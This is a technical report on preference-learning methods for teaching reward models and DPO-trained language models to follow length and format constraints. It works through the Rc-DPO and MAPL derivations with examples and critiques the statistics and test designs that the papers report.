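|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.5% | 248 | 43.9% | 150 | 45.1% | 279 |
| R-DPO | 42.6% | 216 | 43.8% | 151 | 47.0% | 247 |
| LIFT-plus | 47.9% | 154 | 1.0% | 35 | 33.7% | 413 |
| Rc-DPO | 64.3% | 205 | 64.7% | 90 | 59.9% | 280 |

Rc-DPO's replies met all of the "or less" limits and 99.9% of the "or more" limits, compared with 87.7% and 98.3% for ordinary DPO. When prompts set no limit, Rc-DPO's win rate was 12 to 22 points higher than DPO's across the four models tested. Reinforcement learning also gave better results with an Rc-BT reward model than with ordinary or ODIN reward models. In two experiments, the win rates were 44% and 49% with Rc-BT, against 38% and 40% with the ordinary reward models.

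These win rates partly measure brevity, because the instructions to GPT-4o listed conciseness as one of three criteria, along with following the request and overall quality. Brevity can't account for the whole gain, though, since LIFT-plus produced shorter replies but won less often.

Shorter replies also don't prove that a model has lost its length bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but the model then preferred shorter replies, so its bias had reversed. The quality test with rewritten replies is better evidence for Rc-BT than any word count, because a model that preferred short replies would also score 50% on it.

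The comparison with LIFT-plus is somewhat suspect. Its replies averaged 35 words under limits that averaged 180, and those from the Llama model without instruction tuning averaged fewer than 7. Yuan and colleagues had not found such short replies with LIFT.

The training data may explain the difference. For three of the four reward models that allow a check, LIFT-plus has the same length score, to two decimal places, as a version trained on reversed labels without the examples in which both replies meet the limit. Those examples teach a model to use the number in the limit, so if the baseline lacked them, Rc-DPO's lead over it is weak evidence of an advantage over LIFT as Yuan and colleagues designed it.

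### The prompt's normalising term

Comparisons between two prompts are harder to use with DPO because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ in its implicit reward cancels only between responses to the same prompt. With two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ remains.

Leaving it out would distort the comparison. Suppose the reference model meets "at most 120 words" in 90% of its replies and "exactly 90 words" in 20%, and every compliant reply deserves the same reward. Ideal training moves almost all the probability to compliant replies, multiplying their probability by about 1.11 for the easy limit and by 5 for the strict one.

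With $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratios alone give the 90-word reply an implicit reward of 0.01 under the easy limit and 0.16 under the strict limit. The reply meets both limits, but it appears to suit the strict prompt better by 0.15, which is about as large as the whole margin in the earlier DPO example.

Cai and colleagues remove the term in an appendix by exchanging the roles of prompt and reply. They imagine a model $\pi(x \mid y)$ that writes prompts for a given reply. It seeks a high reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Solving for the reward as in DPO gives

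$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(x \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

The normalising term now depends on the reply, which is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. A language model doesn't directly provide the probability of a prompt given a reply, but Bayes' theorem expresses it as $\pi(x,y)/\pi(y)$, and $\pi(y)$ cancels too. For a reply $y$ that suits $x_1$ better than $x_2$, the loss is

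$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_1, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1, y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_2, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2, y)}\right)\right]$$

The joint probability $\pi(x,y)$ equals $\pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, so the loss includes the probability of the prompt as well as that of the response. Ordinary DPO includes only the probability of the response.

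The derivation assumes that the trained model is optimal at generating prompts for given replies. Rc-DPO also trains on the original pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, which assumes that the same model is optimal at generating replies to given prompts. Both assumptions can hold at once if training multiplies the joint probability of each prompt and reply by a factor that grows with their reward.

In that case, the probability of each prompt changes in proportion to $Z(x)$, which restores the missing term. In the example above, the easy prompt would become 4.5 times more probable relative to the strict one. Multiplying the logarithm of 4.5 by $\beta$ gives 0.15, which is the gap that needed correcting.

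Training may not reach this result in practice. The ordinary DPO loss does not train the model to change the probability it assigns to a prompt, so only the new comparisons do. If a developer reused ordinary DPO code, which ignores the probability of the prompt, the uncorrected gap would return. A separate reward model avoids these problems because it outputs $r(x,y)$ directly.

### Functions that write constraints

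In May 2025, Sun and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Rc-BT, extended prompt comparisons to multiple constraints. One half of their method, multi-level aware preference learning (MAPL), uses intra-sample comparisons. This half generates constraints with a set of small functions, one for each type of constraint, instead of asking a language model to write them.

Each function receives a human-ranked reply and an instruction to write a constraint that the reply either meets or breaks. The paper prints one function as an example, which fills in the number in "Your response should contain at least {} words". For the 180-word hiking reply, it works as follows:

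| Instruction to the function | Range for the number | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The reply must meet the constraint | 0 to 180 | at least 120 words |
| The reply must break the constraint | 180 or more | at least 250 words |

The range in the second row mistakenly includes 180. If the function draws that number, the prompt requires at least 180 words, so the 180-word reply meets the constraint but is labelled as breaking it. Starting the range at 181 would fix this.

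The mistake is rare for word counts. If the largest allowed number were 300, it would affect 1 draw in 121. The mistake would be common for small counts if the other functions follow the same pattern. For a reply with three paragraphs and a largest allowed number of six, "at least three paragraphs" would come up in a quarter of draws.

The printed function also sets no upper limit on the range when it receives only one reply that must break the constraint. Python's random number function can't draw from an infinite range, so the real program must differ from the printed one at least there. It may also catch the wrong draws, since Sun and colleagues describe their constraints as verifiable by a program and mention a validation step. Running the word counter on the reply after writing each constraint would be enough to catch them.

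### Two permitted relations

With several constraints in each prompt, a reply can meet some and break others, so the program needs a rule for deciding which prompt the reply serves better. Sun and colleagues allow two relations:

- All against not all: the reply meets every constraint in the winning prompt and breaks at least one in the losing prompt.
- Some against none: the reply meets at least one constraint in the winning prompt and none in the losing prompt.

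The program applies them to both replies of a human-labelled pair, which yields four prompts. With one function for minimum length and another for bulleted lists, the hiking pair might give:

| Reply | Prompt | Added constraints | Reply meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 words, list | wins | at least 120 words, with a bulleted list | both |
| 180 words, list | loses | at least 250 words, with a bulleted list | only the list |
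| 90 words, no list | wins | at least 60 words, with a bulleted list | only the length |
| 90 words, no list | loses | at least 150 words, with a bulleted list | neither |

Other combinations don't give a reliable label. Suppose a reply meets the length and list constraints of one prompt but breaks its ban on commas, and meets only one constraint of a second prompt. The first prompt has the higher count, but a user who needs text without commas for a data file would disagree that the reply fits it better. The two relations avoid such cases because the reply always meets either all or none of the constraints in one of the prompts.

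The rule excludes more cases as the number of constraints per prompt grows. With two constraints in each prompt, it covers every case in which the totals differ. With five, it excludes 6 of the 15 combinations of unequal totals, such as four against two. Some of the excluded cases would have been safe to include. For example, if a reply meets the length and list constraints in one prompt and only the same list constraint in the other, nothing favours the second prompt, even if the reply breaks a ban on commas in both.

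Both replies are useful because whether a reply meets a constraint doesn't depend on how people ranked it. The rejected 90-word reply meets "at least 60 words", and the preferred 180-word reply meets "at least 120 words". Using both doubles the number of comparisons and shows the model that the same constraint can suit one reply and not another. For example, only the 180-word reply meets "at least 150 words".

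Writing $x'_w$ for the winning prompt and $x'_l$ for the losing one, the loss for the reward model has the same form as in Rc-BT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x'_w,\,x'_l,\,y)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x'_w, y) - r(x'_l, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ can be either the preferred or the rejected reply. The general quality of the reply cancels again, so this half of MAPL can't teach a model to prefer the worse hiking reply. Unlike in Rc-BT, both prompts contain constraints, so a model can't identify the winner just by checking for a constraint.

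### Differences between the text and the algorithm

The paper's text and its printed algorithm differ on how the program selects functions. According to the text, the program selects one set of functions for a reply and uses it to write both prompts, so the prompts contain the same types of constraint with different details, as in the hiking table. In the algorithm, the program selects a new set for each prompt. The winning prompt might then require at least 120 words and a list, while the losing prompt requires four paragraphs and no commas.

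The labels are equally valid whether the two prompts use the same types of constraint or different types, but the model learns different things from each. With the same types, the prompts differ only in the details that matter, much like the paired prompts in IOPO. Different types give the model more variety but make it harder to tell which constraint decided the result.

The text and the algorithm also differ in how the relation is chosen. According to the text, the program picks one of the two at random. In the algorithm, preferred replies always receive "all against not all" and rejected replies "some against none". Only preferred replies would then be sure to have a prompt they satisfy completely, and only rejected replies would be sure to have one they fail completely. This links compliance to the human ranking, as the labels in Rc-BT do, whereas random selection would avoid that link.

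### The looser bound always wins

Using the same functions for both prompts opens a shortcut. The analysis that follows is this report's own.

If a reply meets the constraint "at least $N$ words" in the winning prompt but breaks it in the losing prompt, $N$ is at most the reply's length in the winning prompt and greater than that length in the losing prompt. The winning prompt therefore always has the smaller $N$. In the hiking table, the winning and losing values are 120 and 250 in one pair, and 60 and 150 in another.

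No reply could reverse either result. Any reply that meets the 250-word minimum also meets the 120-word minimum, so a longer reply could only produce a tie. The same holds for maximums, where the larger number is the looser limit, and for minimum counts of paragraphs, bullet points or keywords. A model can get all these comparisons right by preferring the prompt with the looser limit, without reading the reply.

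Constraints with two opposite forms don't have this problem. "With a bulleted list" is the correct choice for the 180-word reply and "without a bulleted list" is correct for the 90-word reply, so the model has to detect whether the reply contains a list.

The shortcut works through the prompt term $f(x)$, which doesn't affect the ranking of two replies to the same prompt. Using it doesn't make a model worse at ranking replies, but the model nearly stops learning to compare the number in the prompt with the reply's actual length. Once $f$ alone produces a margin of 4, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.02.

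The printed algorithm weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. The two prompts often contain different types of constraint, so the model can't compare their numbers directly. But most replies meet a minimum of 20 words and fall short of a minimum of 600, so an unusual number is still a clue to which prompt will be preferred.

Rc-BT is less exposed to this problem because one of its two prompts has no length limit, although a very strict or very generous limit in the other prompt gives a similar hint. Its length test also compares two replies to the same prompt, so $f$ cancels and a preference for certain prompts can't explain the scores of 85% to 93%.

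The evidence for MAPL is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues test constraint-following in their reward models on examples made the same way as the training data, so a model that relies on the shortcut could do well. Their DPO models' improvement on IFEval is more convincing because IFEval checks the replies a model writes.

Developers could test whether the prompts alone reveal which one wins by training a small model on the pairs of prompts with the replies removed. If it predicts the winner more than half the time, they do, at least in part. Developers could also include each pair of prompts twice, with a different prompt winning each time. For example, "at least 120 words" and "at most 100 words" could appear once with a 180-word reply, which fits the minimum, and once with a 90-word reply, which fits the maximum. A model that always preferred the same prompt would be right once and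 wrong once.

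## Comparing a preference pair with its multi-instruction version, May 2025

A model trained to compare prompts for a single reply can lower its loss by favouring certain prompts regardless of the reply. The other half of MAPL, which Sun and colleagues call an inter-sample comparison, prevents this. It keeps both human-ranked replies and compares which of two prompts gives the chosen reply the larger margin over the rejected one.

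### Strengthening and weakening a preference

The program adds constraints to the original prompt $x$ in two ways, using the same constraint-writing functions as the other half of MAPL:

- In $x_w$, the chosen reply meets every constraint and the rejected reply breaks at least one. The preference should become stronger.
- In $x_l$, the chosen reply meets none of the constraints and the rejected reply meets at least one. The preference should become weaker.

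If both replies meet some constraints and break others, the program does not use the prompt. The hiking pair might give:

| Prompt | Added constraints | Chosen: 180 words, list | Rejected: 90 words, no list | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_w$ | at least 80 words, with a bulleted list | meets both | meets only the length | larger |
| $x$ | none | | | unchanged |
| $x_l$ | at most 100 words, without a bulleted list | breaks both | meets both | smaller |

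These labels are sound if breaking a given constraint lowers either reply's score by the same number of points. Under $x_w$, only the rejected reply loses points. Under $x_l$, the chosen reply breaks every constraint, so it loses more points than the rejected reply, which breaks only some or none of them.

The labels can be wrong when the size of a violation matters. Suppose $x_l$ requires at least 200 words and no bulleted list. The 180-word reply breaks both constraints and the 90-word reply breaks only the minimum length, so under MAPL's rule the preference should weaken. But the 180-word reply is only 20 words short, while the other is 110 words short. Someone who needs 200 words might prefer the longer reply more strongly than before.

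### From probabilities to margins

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer the chosen reply under a prompt as $p(x) = \sigma(M(x))$. To compare two such probabilities, Sun and colleagues convert each to its log-odds, which recovers the margin:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = M(x)$$

They then use the log-odds as scores in a second Bradley–Terry model, where the competitors are the same preference under two prompts:

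$$P\big(\text{stronger under } x_w \text{ than under } x\big) = \frac{e^{M(x_w)}}{e^{M(x_w)} + e^{M(x)}} = \sigma\big(M(x_w) - M(x)\big)$$

The comparison between $x$ and $x_l$ works the same way. For one original pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = -\log \sigma\big(M(x_w) - M(x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(M(x) - M(x_l)\big)$$

Log-odds are more useful here than probabilities because probabilities bunch together near 100%. For example, margins of 3 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 95% and 99%.

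Suppose the reward model gives the hiking pair these margins:

| Prompt | Margin | Probability that people prefer the long reply |
|---|---|---|
| $x_w$ | 1.5 | 82% |
| $x$ | 0.4 | 60% |
| $x_l$ | −0.3 | 43% |

The differences are 1.1 and 0.7, so the two terms of the loss are about 0.29 and 0.40. Training pushes $M(x_w)$ up with a strength of 0.25 and $M(x_l)$ down with a strength of 0.33. The two terms push the original margin, $M(x)$, in opposite directions, leaving a net upward push of 0.08. That push disappears when $M(x)$ is halfway between the other two margins.

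### What remains after cancellation

If a reward is again the sum of $f(x)$, $g(y)$ and $s(x,y)$, the prompt term $f$ cancels within each margin. The quality term $g$ cancels between the two margins, because both contain the same replies. What remains is the fit between prompts and replies:

$$M(x_w) - M(x) = \big[s(x_w,y_w) - s(x_w,y_l)\big] - \big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]$$

A model therefore can't lower this loss just by favouring prompts with loose limits.

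The quantity has the same form as the one in IOPO. If the two replies are $y_w$ and $y_l$, the four terms in Zhang and colleagues' loss rearrange to $M(x_1) - M(x_2)$. Sun and colleagues cite IOPO only as a way to make data with a language model and don't mention the resemblance. The two methods differ mainly in their data. MAPL uses human-ranked replies where IOPO uses model-written ones, and it compares each constrained prompt with the original.

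A model could still take a shortcut by learning that "at least" favours long replies and "at most" favours short ones, without using the number. A minimum length can separate the two hiking replies only if it lies between 90 and 180 words, and it then always favours the longer one. LIFT discourages this shortcut with limits that both replies meet. The equivalent here would be a pair of prompts with equal margins, but MAPL's loss only covers cases where one margin should be larger.

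### Weakening a preference without reversing it

Label reversal trains the model to prefer the short reply under the unfavourable prompt $x_l$, which pushes $M(x_l)$ below zero, whereas MAPL only pushes $M(x_l)$ below $M(x)$.

The difference is greatest when people had a strong preference for the chosen reply. Suppose breaking a limit costs the long reply one point:

| Margin without the limit | Margin with the limit | Preferred reply with the limit | MAPL loss | Reversal loss |
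|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | short | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2 | long | 0.31 | 2.13 |

MAPL treats the two cases alike because the margin falls by one point in both. Reversal heavily penalises the second, although a much better reply might reasonably win even if it breaks the limit.

The simple model used earlier to examine reversal also shows why MAPL disturbs the human ranking less. Suppose the long reply leads by $m$ for general quality, and breaking the constraints lowers a reply's score by $p$. The long reply's margin is then $m + p$ under $x_w$, $m$ under $x$ and $m - p$ under $x_l$. Both differences in the MAPL loss equal $p$, so the loss trains the model to penalise violations without directly changing $m$, whereas a reversed pair lowers $m$. A real network uses shared weights for $m$ and $p$, so the loss may still affect $m$ indirectly.

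MAPL allows the winner to change but doesn't require it. Its loss keeps falling as $p$ grows, so long training could reverse most weak preferences and eventually some strong ones. At $p = 3$, the gradient on each difference has a magnitude of only 0.05, and pairs with an original margin above 3 still have the same winner.

Conversely, a smaller margin may not be enough when the user needs the other reply. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) reports that after ordinary DPO in one direction, a model ranked replies correctly under 99.3% of the original prompts but only 9.9% of the changed ones, which called for the opposite ranking. The paper's method, which trains in both directions, raised the second figure to 59.6%, while the average margin under the original prompts fell from 0.85 to 0.67. Sun and colleagues don't report how often MAPL changes the winner.

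### The DPO version and the combined objective

This half of MAPL works with DPO without a special derivation, unlike comparisons of two prompts for one reply. Each margin compares two replies to one prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, as in the standard DPO loss. Developers can therefore calculate all three margins with ordinary DPO code and put them into $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}$.

The full MAPL objective adds the human ranking and both kinds of synthetic comparison with equal weight:

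$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAPL}} = -\log \sigma\big(M(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}$$

In the example, the human ranking contributes 0.51 and the comparison of margins contributes 0.69. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$ also contains two terms, so only one of the five terms for each original pair comes directly from a human judgement. That term is still essential, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}$ depends only on differences between margins and a model could satisfy it while preferring the worse reply under all three prompts.

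### When no suitable constraint exists

As in M-LIFT, no minimum length can favour the 90-word reply, because the 180-word reply would meet it too. In such cases, the function printed in the paper returns an empty string. For the hiking pair, the possibilities are:

| Type of constraint | Can favour the 180-word reply with a list | Can favour the 90-word reply without a list |
|---|---|---|
| At least $N$ words | yes, with $N$ from 91 to 180 | no |
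| At most $N$ words | no | yes, with $N$ from 90 to 179 |
| With a bulleted list | yes | no |
| Without a bulleted list | no | yes |
| In English (both replies comply) | no | no |

The printed algorithm has no step for handling empty strings. If every selected function returns an empty string, the new prompt is identical to the original, so the difference between the margins is zero and the example provides no training signal.

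The problem is worse when only some of the functions fail. To build $x_l$, the algorithm picks at least one constraint that the rejected reply should meet and lets both replies break the rest. Suppose it picks a minimum length, but the function returns an empty string, and the algorithm then adds "at least six paragraphs", which both replies break. The example is labelled as weakening the preference, but nothing in the new prompt favours the rejected reply. The program needs to check the finished prompt against both replies and try again if it doesn't fit the intended relation.

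The same check would catch the function's endpoint mistake, which matters most here when the two replies have similar counts. For example, if the chosen reply has four paragraphs and the rejected one has three, the function picks a minimum of three or four, and both replies meet a minimum of three.

### Training cost

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that MAPL needs more computation but give no training times. Counting the scores that a reward model must calculate for each original pair gives a rough idea:

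| Part of the objective | Additional scores |
|---|---|
| Human ranking: two replies under $x$ | 2 |
| Prompt comparisons: two prompts for each reply | 4 |
| Margin comparisons: two replies under $x_w$ and under $x_l$ | 4 |
| Total | 10 |

Ordinary training needs only the first two, so MAPL needs five times as many. M-LIFT, with its three preference pairs, needs six. MAPL needs ten if the program reuses the scores under $x$, and fourteen if it processes every comparison separately. The DPO version also needs probabilities from the reference model, though a developer can calculate those once and store them.

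Training time may not rise in proportion, since IOPO took only about 30% longer than DPO even though it uses twice as many scores per example. However, Zhang and colleagues don't say whether both runs used the same number of examples.

A lower-memory version of IOPO, with three scores instead of four, used about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO and lost 0.48% of the performance on average. But in MAPL's DPO version, the $Z$ terms would no longer cancel if one of the four scores were dropped.

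### Does the Bradley–Terry model fit these comparisons?

The Bradley–Terry model describes people who sometimes disagree, but a program determines MAPL's synthetic labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a precise condition for when the model fits. For any two replies $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt, there must be positive numbers $h(x,y)$ and $h(x,y')$ such that

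$$\frac{\text{how often } y \text{ beats } y'}{\text{how often } y' \text{ beats } y} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

For MAPL, the competitors are the same preference under two prompts, and the program always gives the same answer. The denominator on the left is zero, so no positive numbers satisfy the condition. The best fit would be an infinite gap between the margins.

Azar and colleagues, cited by Sun, Shen and Ton, warned that such one-sided labels can cause overfitting in DPO. In practice, short training and weights shared across examples keep the gaps finite. The size of a gap then depends partly on when training stops, so a gap of 1.1 doesn't mean that 75% of people would find the preference stronger under $x_w$.

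The way the program builds the prompts also suggests that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits if the winner and loser are drawn independently for each prompt, but warn that it may not if someone makes the winning reply by editing the losing one. MAPL makes $x_w$ by adding text to $x$, which creates a similar dependence, although their analysis concerns replies rather than prompts. Dependence alone doesn't prove a poor fit, because independently drawn data can sometimes produce the same preferences.

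When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known preferences. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model and 6.6 points when they didn't. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases. A poorly fitting model can therefore learn useful scores but give unreliable probabilities.

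Sun, Shen and Ton point out that any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards also preserves which reply is best. But comparing margins requires more than the right order. Suppose the two replies score 2 and 1 under $x$, and 5 and 3.5 under $x_w$. The margin grows from 1 to 1.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps all four in the same order, but the margin then shrinks from 0.41 to 0.37. MAPL's comparison therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, which human rankings alone may not determine well.

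The scale can also vary between prompts. If annotators agree more when a prompt contains a clear constraint, the log-odds can rise without any change in the difference in quality between the replies. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a single comparison between two replies can't separate the scale from the difference in quality. MAPL has one human comparison for the original prompt and none for the constrained ones, so a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap in quality. This doesn't invalidate its rule about preference probabilities.

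The way pairs are made can also change margins. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses pairs whose winner is the best of $N$ sampled replies and finds that the learned margins grow in proportion to $N$, even if nobody's preferences change.

Large margins also do not guarantee accuracy on other data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on several human preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on HH-RLHF had larger margins than the one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8) but lower accuracy (74.0% against 78.4%). They attribute this partly to connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. MAPL's synthetic comparisons cover only differences created by verifiable constraints, so even large gaps between its margins would be weak evidence about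 constraints on tone or content.

Direct judgements of preference strength would provide some of the missing evidence. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains on labels that show which of two preferences is stronger, even when their prompts differ. MAPL makes the same kind of comparison, but only between pairs that share replies. If several people judged whether adding "at most 100 words" weakened their preference for the long hiking reply, their disagreement would also indicate how far apart the two margins should be.

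## Checking the synthetic data against human-labelled originals

MAPL's objective includes the human ranking, but a trained model may still drift away from it. Sun and colleagues checked for this with pairs that they kept out of training. They trained on 90% of their OpenAssistant pairs and took two measurements on the other 10%:

- Semantic quality is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred reply the higher score. The prompt is the original one, without added constraints.
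- Instruction following is the share of prompt comparisons that the model gets right. For each reply in a held-out pair, MAPL's functions write one prompt that the reply should serve better and one that it should serve worse.

The "vanilla" model below learned only from the original pairs.

| Measure and model | Vanilla | M-LIFT | MuSC | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Qwen2 1.5B | 64.17% | 77.22% | 69.03% | 91.81% |
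| Instruction following, Qwen2 7B | 68.75% | 81.67% | 72.50% | 94.31% |
| Instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.75% | 82.92% | 75.28% | 94.31% |
| Semantic quality, Qwen2 1.5B | 60.56% | 60.00% | 55.28% | 61.94% |
| Semantic quality, Qwen2 7B | 61.94% | 60.56% | 61.39% | 63.89% |
| Semantic quality, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.22% | 61.67% | 60.28% | 63.33% |

MAPL scores best in every row. Sun and colleagues conclude that MAPL teaches models to follow several constraints without harming semantic quality, and that M-LIFT does some harm by reversing labels.

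### How many pairs the percentages represent

The paper doesn't give the size of the two test sets, but it can be inferred from the percentages. To two decimal places, every quality score matches a whole number of items out of 360, and every instruction-following score matches a whole number out of 720. 720 is twice 360, as expected with one comparison for each reply. The full dataset would then contain about 3,600 pairs, slightly more than the 3,200 that Yuan and colleagues took from OpenAssistant.

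With 360 pairs, a quality score near 62% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. (The standard error is the typical error from testing on a limited sample.) In whole pairs, the differences from the vanilla model are small:

| Method | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-LIFT | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| MuSC | −19 | −2 | −7 |
| MAPL | +5 | +7 | +4 |

All the models judged the same 360 pairs, so a comparison of two models depends only on the pairs where they disagree. For Qwen2 7B, M-LIFT judged five fewer pairs correctly than the vanilla model. That loss would be most significant if the two models disagreed on only those five pairs, but even then chance alone would produce a five-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, 1 time in 16. The loss therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. MAPL's gain of seven pairs reaches it only if the two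 models disagreed on nine pairs or fewer, and separately trained models probably disagree on many more.

MuSC's loss of 19 pairs on the smallest model is more likely to be real. It would be statistically significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 80 pairs.

M-LIFT lost pairs on all three models, and MAPL gained pairs on all three. This consistency is some evidence of a real effect, but all three models were tested on the same pairs, so a few unusual pairs could have moved all three results in the same direction. If two models' results differ on a tenth of the pairs, a test would need about 2,000 pairs for a gap the size of M-LIFT's on Qwen2 7B to be significant.

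### What a quality score near 62% can show

A quality score near 62% may be only slightly better than always choosing the longer reply would achieve. In the OpenAssistant test that Cai and colleagues used, the preferred reply was the longer one in about 60% of pairs, and the same may be true of Sun and colleagues' held-out pairs.

This makes changes in the score hard to interpret. A model that stopped relying on length could lose points even if it became better at judging content, and a model could keep its score by relying on length more. Sun and colleagues don't test on Cai and colleagues' rewritten replies, in which the preferred reply is shorter half the time, though these would separate the effects of length and content.

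Low scores are normal for this kind of task, because people often disagree about which reply is better. PPE, a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), includes real human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores between 59% and 64% on those preferences for eight earlier open reward models, and 70.6% for its own 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3. MAPL's score of 63.89% comes from different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a modest score doesn't by itself mean a model is broken.

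### A test made like the training data

The gains in instruction following are far too large to be sampling error. On Qwen2 7B, MAPL beats M-LIFT by 12.6 points, and with 720 comparisons the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points.

The problem is that only MAPL was trained on the test's format, in which each item presents one reply and two prompts. MAPL's training data contains thousands of such items, while the vanilla model and M-LIFT learned only from comparisons between two replies. In 2023, Shen and colleagues called a similar comparison unfair.

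The test also can't reveal errors in the recipe. If a function writes a constraint that a reply meets, but the reply is labelled as breaking it, the same mistake appears in both the training data and the test, and a model that learned the mistake gets credit for it. A model also gets credit for learning any shortcut in the prompts, such as preferring the looser of two limits.

A fairer test would give the model one prompt with constraints and two replies, only one of which complies. Reward models make this kind of comparison in practice. None of the methods would have a special advantage, although the format is closest to M-LIFT's training data. Sun and colleagues don't report such a test for their reward models.

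### IFEval and MT-Bench

The tests of language models trained with DPO are less dependent on MAPL's format, because they evaluate new replies. The IFEval results, all under the strict rules, were:

| Measure and model | Vanilla | M-LIFT | MuSC | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, Qwen2 1.5B | 26.30% | 35.00% | 27.39% | 42.65% |
| Prompt level, Qwen2 7B | 49.26% | 56.30% | 48.53% | 57.54% |
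| Prompt level, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.04% | 70.40% | 64.88% | 71.51% |
| Instruction level, Qwen2 1.5B | 36.78% | 46.15% | 38.83% | 54.77% |
| Instruction level, Qwen2 7B | 59.13% | 64.54% | 58.90% | 66.11% |
| Instruction level, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.00% | 78.52% | 74.46% | 79.24% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each prompt-level score has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat their results as independent, and probably somewhat less because both answer the same prompts. MAPL's lead over M-LIFT is 7.7 points on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), which is hard to explain by chance. On the two larger models, the lead is 1.2 and 1.1 points, which chance could easily produce. The evidence that MAPL improves constraint following more than label reversal does therefore comes mainly from the smallest model.

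Sun and colleagues don't give scores for the models before DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before any further training, Zhang and colleagues measured 74.3% and Kim and colleagues measured 71.7%, compared with 71.5% after MAPL. Test settings differ between teams, but these scores suggest that training on OpenAssistant pairs made the model worse at following constraints and that MAPL's extra examples roughly made up the loss. MAPL did improve Qwen2 7B, which scored 57.5%, compared with the 51.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured before training.

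Overlap between the training constraints and IFEval could also explain some of the gains. The paper names only one of the functions it used, the one for minimum word counts, which IFEval also tests. If most of the functions cover constraint types in IFEval, the models were trained on the same types they were tested on. Kim and colleagues deliberately avoided this by training on 23 types that IFEval doesn't contain. M-LIFT and MAPL use the same functions, so any overlap would inflate both methods' leads over the vanilla model and MuSC without favouring one over the other.

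MuSC needs its own kind of data, so Sun and colleagues trained it on the dataset its developers released rather than on OpenAssistant. Its weaker agreement with OpenAssistant's rankings may simply be because it wasn't trained on them. Sun and colleagues also write that MuSC improves on vanilla DPO in IFEval, but their table shows it slightly behind on both larger models.

MT-Bench is the only check on the quality of the replies that the DPO models write. The paper gives average scores for two models:

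| Method | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 7.26 | 7.73 |
| M-LIFT | 6.99 | 7.45 |
| MAPL | 7.22 | 7.75 |

On MT-Bench, M-LIFT lost 0.27 and 0.28 points, while MAPL stayed level. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. If the gap between two models varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gap has a standard error of 0.22, so neither loss is clearly distinguishable from noise. But the losses are consistent with each other and with the small losses in the reward-model test, which makes some harm from M-LIFT plausible. These results are weaker evidence about LIFT, which reverses fewer labels and whose MT-Bench scores changed by at most 0.13 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

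### Each half of MAPL on its own

Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen2 7B with each half of the method separately:

| Training | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | 49.26% | 59.13% |
| Only comparisons of two prompts for one reply | 56.25% | 65.99% |
| Only comparisons of margins | 54.04% | 62.53% |
| Both | 57.54% | 66.11% |

The comparisons of two prompts raised the prompt-level score by 7.0 points on their own, and the margin comparisons raised it by 4.8. Using both raised it by 8.3 points, only 1.3 more than the comparisons of two prompts alone. Adding the margin comparisons to them also raised the share of constraints met by 0.12 points, which is one of IFEval's roughly 830 constraints. The two halves therefore seem to have much the same effect, although Sun and colleagues describe them as mutually reinforcing.

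Comparing margins may still help preserve the human ranking, which IFEval doesn't measure. The quality scores and MT-Bench might show this, but the paper reports them only for the full method.

### Three separate questions

Whether synthetic preference data is sound depends on three questions, which a single score can easily blur together:

- Does the trained model still share the old human preferences?
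- Does each reply really meet or break the constraints as the label claims?
- Would people who read the combined prompt agree with the new label?

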